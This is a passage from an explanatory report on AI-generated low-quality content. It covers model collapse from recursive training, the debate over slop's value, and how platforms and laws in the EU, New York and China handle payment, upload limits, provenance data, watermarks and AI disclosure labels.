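3. A second model learns only from those 1,000 texts. If none covers the dialect, the model never learns about it and can't pass it on.
4. If the dialect survives, the next model faces the same risk. After five rounds there is about a 73% chance that the dialect has vanished, and after ten rounds about 84%.

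A subject that fills half of the texts faces almost no such risk, so the models' output drifts towards what is common. The drift is faster if models also produce typical answers more often than their training data does. If the model in each round writes about the dialect only 80% as often as its training data does, the dialect's frequency will fall to about 11% of its original level after ten rounds.

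In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by the previous version. The output first lost rare material and eventually turned into nonsense. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text in every round.

A simple calculation shows why human text helps. Let h be the share of human text in the training data, and k how often a model writes about the dialect compared with how often its training data does. After many rounds, the dialect's frequency in the training data settles at this fraction of its original level:

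h / [1 − (1 − h) × k]

If k is 0.8, the dialect disappears without human text. It settles at 36% of its original frequency when a tenth of the training data is human-written, and at 83% when half is. Human text preserves the dialect only if it still contains it, so a developer who saved only newspaper articles might lose the dialect anyway.

Shumailov's main experiment also differs from ordinary training because each new dataset replaced the old one, whereas developers can keep their old data and add to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that errors stopped building up when each round added AI text to the existing data.

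Developers deliberately train models on AI text, as Meta did with its first model for writing ads. Meta then trained AdLlama using click data, which added information that no model had generated. Checking a model's answers against facts, tests or human choices can also keep its mistakes out of the next model's training data.

Developers also filter web pages before training. One common filter, which *DeGenTWeb* also uses, discards pages that are repetitive or contain little ordinary prose. This removes crude spam but not fluent AI articles, which are expensive to detect. For *DeGenTWeb*, a commercial detector good enough to recognize the newest models' writing would have cost over 300 times as much as running the free detector it used.

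So far, the spread of AI text has not stopped models from improving. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. This is strong evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence about dialects and other rare subjects, because a model can get better at freelance projects while losing knowledge that those projects never require.

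### The argument over slop's value

People also disagree about whether slop is bad. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers and colleagues argue that it can meet demand that people can't. Humanity already produces far more content than anyone could watch, but little of it suits one person's peculiar tastes. Their example is a child who would love to see a video of their own father dancing wildly in his underwear. Somebody else's father wouldn't be nearly as funny, and the child's own father probably won't do it, but AI can make the video for almost nothing.

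Slop has been compared with kitsch, the sentimental, mass-produced art that critics once dismissed and some later came to value, and it might earn the same respect in time.

Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* that the dancing father isn't a good example of slop. Kommers and colleagues define slop as mass-producible and lacking any intention to communicate, but this video is for one child and has an obvious joke. It shows that AI can satisfy a private wish, which is different from having a social function. The example also doesn't account for the father, who may not want the video to exist.

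This part of the reply is convincing. The makers of most slop that earns money want the same video to reach millions of strangers, so the benefits of a private joke are a poor defense of content like Shrimp Jesus.

But the claim about unmet demand doesn't depend on that example. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate a 7% gain for readers, which suggests that some AI books serve tastes that other books don't. The number of new travel titles grew ninefold, perhaps because AI makes it worthwhile to write guides to places few people visit. However, the number of titles doesn't show whether those guides are any good.

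Nishal and colleagues also question where the demand for synthetic content comes from. Platforms design their apps to keep people scrolling, so a person who watches AI videos for an hour may be responding to the app's design rather than getting something they wanted. They argue that satisfying a habit a company created for profit should count for less than satisfying a real need.

The distinction matters, but it is hard to apply. Recommender systems encourage people to watch human-made videos too, so the objection applies to much of social media, not just slop. Nishal and colleagues don't measure how much of the demand for slop is created by platforms, and they call for surveys and interviews about why people watch it. Researchers could also run an experiment that lets people switch off AI videos, then ask them a month later whether they want the videos back. If most people who had watched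 them every day preferred to leave them off, their earlier viewing would be poor evidence that they valued the videos.

Slop can also affect people who never watch it, so viewers' satisfaction isn't a full measure of its effects. Nishal and colleagues mention the energy that AI models use, the growing power of large technology companies and the manipulation of elections. They also argue that slop can damage the communities in which art gains its value. Fan fiction, for example, gained respect partly because its writers share conventions, exchange stories and comment on each other's work. Kitsch was also something people had in common, whereas a video made for one viewer gives other people nothing to discuss.

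These are reasons to look beyond individual preferences, but Nishal and colleagues don't estimate the size of any of the harms. The argument about shared culture also applies better to personalized videos, which may leave people with nothing to talk about, than to Shrimp Jesus, which millions of people saw and many enjoyed making fun of together.

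## Labels, payment rules and limits on AI content

Platforms have mostly tried to reduce slop without removing it. One way is to stop paying for it.

### Withholding payment

YouTube has long refused to share advertising revenue with channels that post repetitive material. In July 2025 it renamed this rule "inauthentic content" and specified that it covers mass-produced videos. The rule doesn't forbid AI. A channel that breaks it can stay on YouTube and appear in recommendations, but its owner gets no share of the ad income.

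In the earlier example, a producer spent 10 cents per item and earned an average of $1.02, because one item in 1,000 got a million views. If YouTube withheld half of that income, the producer would still make an average profit of 41 cents per item, and would lose money only if YouTube withheld more than 90%. A human creator who spends $50 on a video that earns $60 would lose money if YouTube withheld more than 17%, so careless enforcement that also withheld income from human creators would drive them out first.

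YouTube could control nearly all the money it pays out by checking only the hits before paying for them, because the one upload in 1,000 that becomes a hit gets 98% of the views.

Producers can respond by varying their templates, opening new channels or earning money elsewhere. YouTube's rule wouldn't affect income from selling lessons, for example, as the boy in Burkina Faso did. Kapwing counted 63 billion views on slop channels, but this figure doesn't show whether the rule works. The channels may have collected many of those views before the rule changed, and a channel can attract views without earning anything.

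In music, Deezer's limits on payments and recommendations haven't stopped AI uploads from growing. Musicians usually send a track to many streaming services, so one service has little power over what they earn. If Deezer supplies 2% of a track's income, its rules can remove at most that 2%.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the past year, a rule it can apply without detecting AI. Someone with 3,000 AI songs that each get 900 plays a year earns nothing from 2.7 million plays. But the rule also takes money from human musicians with small audiences, and it gives fraudsters a reason to aim their bots at fewer songs.

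Advertisers can use exclusion lists to withhold money from websites, but operators can cheaply move to new addresses. If a site earns $100 a day and a new address costs $50 to set up, the operator makes $650 even if every advertiser excludes the site after a week. The number of slop sites DoubleVerify found rose fivefold in a year despite such lists, though the count doesn't measure how much money the lists withheld from those sites.

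An inclusion list names the only sites where an ad may run, so a site's operator can't get the ad by moving to a new address. But the list also shuts out honest new sites.

### Limiting uploads

Mass producers depend on making many attempts, so a platform can also limit how many items each account can publish. In September 2023, Amazon began allowing self-publishers no more than three new titles a day. At the earlier average profit of 92 cents an item, three items a day would bring in $2.76. A producer would need about 36 accounts to make $100 a day, so such a limit works only if the platform can tell when one person owns many accounts.

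Amazon lets each account publish up to three books a day, far more than anyone can write. Monthly ebook releases passed 300,000 by late 2025, and about 3,300 accounts publishing at the limit could have published that many. The limit stops someone from uploading thousands of books overnight but does little to reduce the total number of books.

The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has a much tighter limit. Since October 1, 2026, it has allowed each submitter to post only two papers a month. ArXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI, after monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years. Submissions still rose from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, *Times Higher Education* reported in November 2026.

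The cap may have stopped many papers even though the total rose 4.4%. If 500 people would otherwise have posted four papers each, it stopped 1,000. Doubling in two years means growth of about 2.9% a month, so the trend alone would have brought about 41,550 papers in October. The actual figure was 600 higher, but submissions also vary with conference deadlines and the academic year.

One month of data shows that the cap didn't cause a large, immediate fall in submissions. Few people may have been posting more than two papers a month, or frequent submitters may have found a way around the cap. It applies to the submitter, so four co-authors can post eight papers a month by taking turns. A better test would follow the most frequent submitters and their co-authors for a year and check whether moderators saw fewer thin papers.

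### Wikipedia's ban

Wikipedia earns no ad income from extra page views, and volunteers have to check new articles. One reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In August 2025, English Wikipedia began allowing editors to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion, which avoids a discussion that can take a week. Editors look for invented sources and phrases a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".

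In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned using language models to write or rewrite articles. People can still use them to copyedit their own writing and to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages. The ban is much harder to enforce than the 2025 rule because it also covers careful AI writing with no obvious mistakes. A tool introduced in September 2026 warns people when they paste text containing hidden data from a chatbot, but they can avoid the warning by removing the data.

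Counting deleted articles wouldn't show how well the ban works, since it would miss AI text that nobody noticed. Still, a ban suits Wikipedia better than Facebook, because Wikipedia publishes one kind of writing, requires sources for it and has volunteers who read it closely.

### Letting users choose

A platform can also let users choose how much AI content they see. In October 2025, Pinterest introduced a setting that lets people see fewer AI pictures in categories such as art, fashion and home decor.

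Pinterest's setting for reducing AI-generated pictures can act only on those Pinterest has identified. Suppose 40 of every 100 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and the filter removes 80% of those and wrongly removes 5% of the human-made ones. The user then sees 8 AI-generated pictures and 57 human-made ones, so the AI share falls from 40% to about 12%. Human artists lose 5% of their views from users who wanted to see more human work.

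Few people change default settings, so low use of a filter wouldn't prove that most users like AI pictures.

### How files get labels and lose them

A disclosure label tells viewers that an item was made with AI but doesn't remove it. Before an item can be labelled, someone has to know that AI made it. The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the uploader ticks a box. This costs a platform almost nothing, but it fails when uploaders don't want to disclose their use of AI. Even an honest answer may not reach the public. For example, Amazon asks self-publishers whether a book contains AI-generated text but doesn't show buyers the answer.

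Provenance data, stored inside a file, records which tool made or edited it. Under C2PA, a standard created by a coalition of technology and media companies, the tool signs the record cryptographically so that others can detect tampering. The news industry's standards body, IPTC, offers a simpler text field for the same purpose. A screenshot loses both kinds of data, and many programs discard them when saving a new copy.

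Platforms may also fail to read metadata that is still in the file. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram recognized some images from Meta AI as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI had used the IPTC field, which those three platforms apparently don't check. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the tests and describes the results as highly inconsistent. Meta didn't seem to add C2PA data to its own AI images, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

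A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, so it can survive when the file's data disappears. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes across a whole image, and software can often find the pattern even in a cropped piece. A language model has to hide the signal in its choice of words. In one well-known scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a new division for each word of the text, and the model slightly favors green. Someone with the key can then calculate:

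z = (G − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

Here n is the number of words, G is the number of green ones, and half the vocabulary is green at each step. If 130 words out of 200 are green, z is 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts would score that high. If someone rewrites half of the text, the number of green words falls to about 115 and z falls to 2.1. About one in 50 ordinary texts would score that high, so the result is too weak to justify a label. People can also avoid the watermark by using an open model that doesn't add one.

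When a platform identifies an ad as AI-made, it may not make this obvious. In June 2026, Meta began putting information about AI use, including the use of other companies' tools, in an "About this ad" section, according to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025, since updated by Meta). Users have to open a three-dot menu to find it. According to Google's *AI Transparency in ads*, Google's disclosures also appear only after a click, in a section called My Ads Center. Such notices probably reduce clicks on ads only slightly because few people see them.

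Labeling only some AI content can mislead people about the rest. If AI made 20% of the items in a feed and the platform labels half of those, one in nine unlabeled items is AI-made. Viewers who have learned to look for labels may trust these unlabeled AI items more than they otherwise would.

### The scan of Meta ads

In September 2026, Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, searched Meta's public Ad Library for 509 companies, including Temu, Wayfair and Lufthansa. It ran 37,768 images and videos through its own detector, which flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of the flagged files had ad text that mentioned AI (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). About 70% of the flagged files that Resemble categorized were meant to pass as real photographs or videos, and 46% showed a person.

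Two in 3,379 is an extremely low rate, but it measures only what advertisers wrote in their ads. An ad whose text doesn't mention AI could still have a notice in Meta's menu.

A search for a brand's name also returns ads from retailers, affiliates and scammers who use the name, so not all of the ads came from the brand itself. Resemble sorted the files by advertiser and found that 28,463 came from the brands' own pages.

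Resemble calls all its rates minimums because the main scan didn't examine sound. In a separate set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, 62 of 142 fakes were detected from sound alone. But the rates are minimums only if the detector rarely flags human-made files. If it caught 90% of AI files and wrongly flagged 5% of human-made ones, more than half of the 3,379 flagged files would be human-made. None of the 971 files Resemble checked had provenance data, but it could have been lost when an advertiser or Meta processed the files.

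The scan also can't show how many advertisers broke the law. Meta removes US commercial ads from the public library once they stop running, so Resemble couldn't find out where most of the ads had appeared.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's labeling rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, are all now in force. They began to apply on August 2, 2026, but AI systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

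Companies that provide AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the images, sound, video and text that those systems generate. People and organizations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has checked its substance, not just its spelling, and taken responsibility for publishing it.

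The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a deepfake as material made or altered with AI that closely resembles real or plausible people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Private use is exempt from the obligations, but someone who regularly makes money from AI videos counts as a professional. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

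The duty to add machine-readable marks has exceptions for routine editing. The European Commission (2026) lists spelling corrections, minor cropping and translation among them, but not replacing a person or object in a way that changes a picture's meaning.

New York's law is narrower. Since June 9, 2026, it has required people who make ads to disclose any "synthetic performer", an AI-made human character who isn't recognizable as a real person (Protzmann, 2026, *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*). The law applies only if they know the ad contains one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

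| Case | Visible label under Article 50? | Label under New York's law? |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic but invented customer in a shoe ad | Probably | Yes |
| An AI version of a real celebrity in an ad | Yes | No, because the person is real |
| A bookstore's slogan rewritten by Meta's tool | No | No |
| An unchecked AI article about bus passes on a news site | Yes | No |
| A fake coup video posted by someone who regularly earns money this way | Yes | No, unless it is an ad |
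| Shrimp Jesus | Probably not, because nobody could plausibly photograph him | No |

The laws therefore address deception more than low-quality content, so a content farm could post hundreds of absurd talking-cat videos a day without having to label any of them.

China gives platforms a larger role. Under rules in force since September 1, 2025, AI services must visibly label content that could mislead the public and put a hidden mark in the file's data. Platforms must check uploads for the mark. If they find none, but the uploader declares AI use or they see other signs of it, they must label the item as possibly or probably AI-generated. India also requires labels on some ads, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026).

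The EU and New York place most of the labeling duty on whoever makes or uses the ad. The AI Act does not require hosting services to preserve marks and labels, although the Commission "strongly" encourages them to, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop* reports that Meta has said it will sign a voluntary EU code on labeling.

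Advertisers in the EU probably can't rely on a label inside Meta's menu to disclose deepfakes. The Commission says people must be able to notice a deepfake label without taking any special action, and opening a menu looks like such an action.

It is too early to tell how much effect these laws have had. Resemble collected the ads after the EU and New York rules had begun to apply, so it is discouraging that almost none disclosed AI use in their text. But some of the ads may have been older, and the EU doesn't require labels on content made before August 2.

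### Why advertisers stay silent

An advertiser that discloses its use of AI can lose business to one that doesn't. In the earlier auction, an AI picture raised the value of a $1 bid to $7.60 per thousand impressions, which beat a rival bid worth $7.00. If a label cut clicks by 31%, as in the NYU–Emory campaign, the bid would be worth $5.24 and would lose. The platform would also earn less, because the winner would pay $5.24 instead of $7.00.

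If the rival's ad were also AI-made and both advertisers had to label their ads, the values would be $5.24 for the first advertiser and $4.83 for the rival, so the first would win again. A law can therefore remove the disadvantage an advertiser faces when it labels its AI ads and other AI advertisers don't, but both would still lose ground to human-made ads.

Public opinion gives advertisers another reason not to disclose their use of AI. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 49% of Americans viewed using AI to create ads negatively and only 19% viewed it positively. When Advertiser Perceptions (2026) surveyed people who work in advertising, only 17% thought companies should always disclose AI use. In Wu and colleagues' model, many creators also hide their use of AI when there is no penalty.

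The advertising industry's own rules are less demanding. IAB (2026), a framework from a digital advertising trade association, calls for disclosure when realistic synthetic people play primary roles, or when an ad shows a living person at an event that never happened. It exempts routine editing and obviously stylized characters. The rules are voluntary, so they mostly help advertisers who already want to disclose.

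A fine deters an advertiser only if it is large enough and likely enough. If a label would cost a campaign $30,000 in profit, a $1,000 fine wouldn't deter the advertiser even if it were certain. New York could deter the advertiser by counting every version of an ad as a separate violation. If the advertiser had a 1% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $3 million. The EU's maximum is high enough for that, but national authorities may hesitate to impose such a fine over one picture.

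### The case against broad rules

AI labels can hurt creators who did nearly all of the work themselves. In May 2024, Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" and found that the label was appearing on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. It changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new label is more accurate but less useful, because it can apply both to a photo from which AI removed a speck of dust and to a scene generated entirely by AI.

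Broad rules are also hardest on small advertisers. Before the 2026 deadlines, even large brands were asking their trade association for guidance, and their legal teams wanted answers, according to Digiday's *The ad industry has an AI label problem*. A bookstore with a $200 campaign can't spend $500 on legal advice. The EU rules can even favor large companies. According to Mishcon de Reya, a company that commissions an ad from an agency and doesn't control how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer, so the agency has the labeling duty. A bookstore owner who makes a picture with Meta's tool is a deployer. Small advertisers also gained the most from AI images in the Taboola data, so a label that reduces clicks may hurt them more.

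A narrower rule could require labels only where the use of AI might change what a buyer concludes. A bookstore could then put an AI-made dragon on a poster without a label. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026) finds the case for disclosure much stronger when an AI picture supports a specific claim, such as how many stains a detergent removes. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* says that EU guidance similarly treats an AI picture of a product as a deepfake if it could mislead people about the product's appearance or use.

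Rules against low quality are the hardest to defend. Weedon and colleagues warn that a very broad definition of slop could invite charges of bias or arbitrariness, much as loose use of the word "misinformation" led to claims of censorship. Even professional editors rarely agree on what is slop, so a creator who lost income because one reviewer called a video slop could reasonably expect a second reviewer to disagree. Upload limits avoid that dispute, but one strict enough to stop a content farm may also stop a cartoonist who posts several drawings a day.
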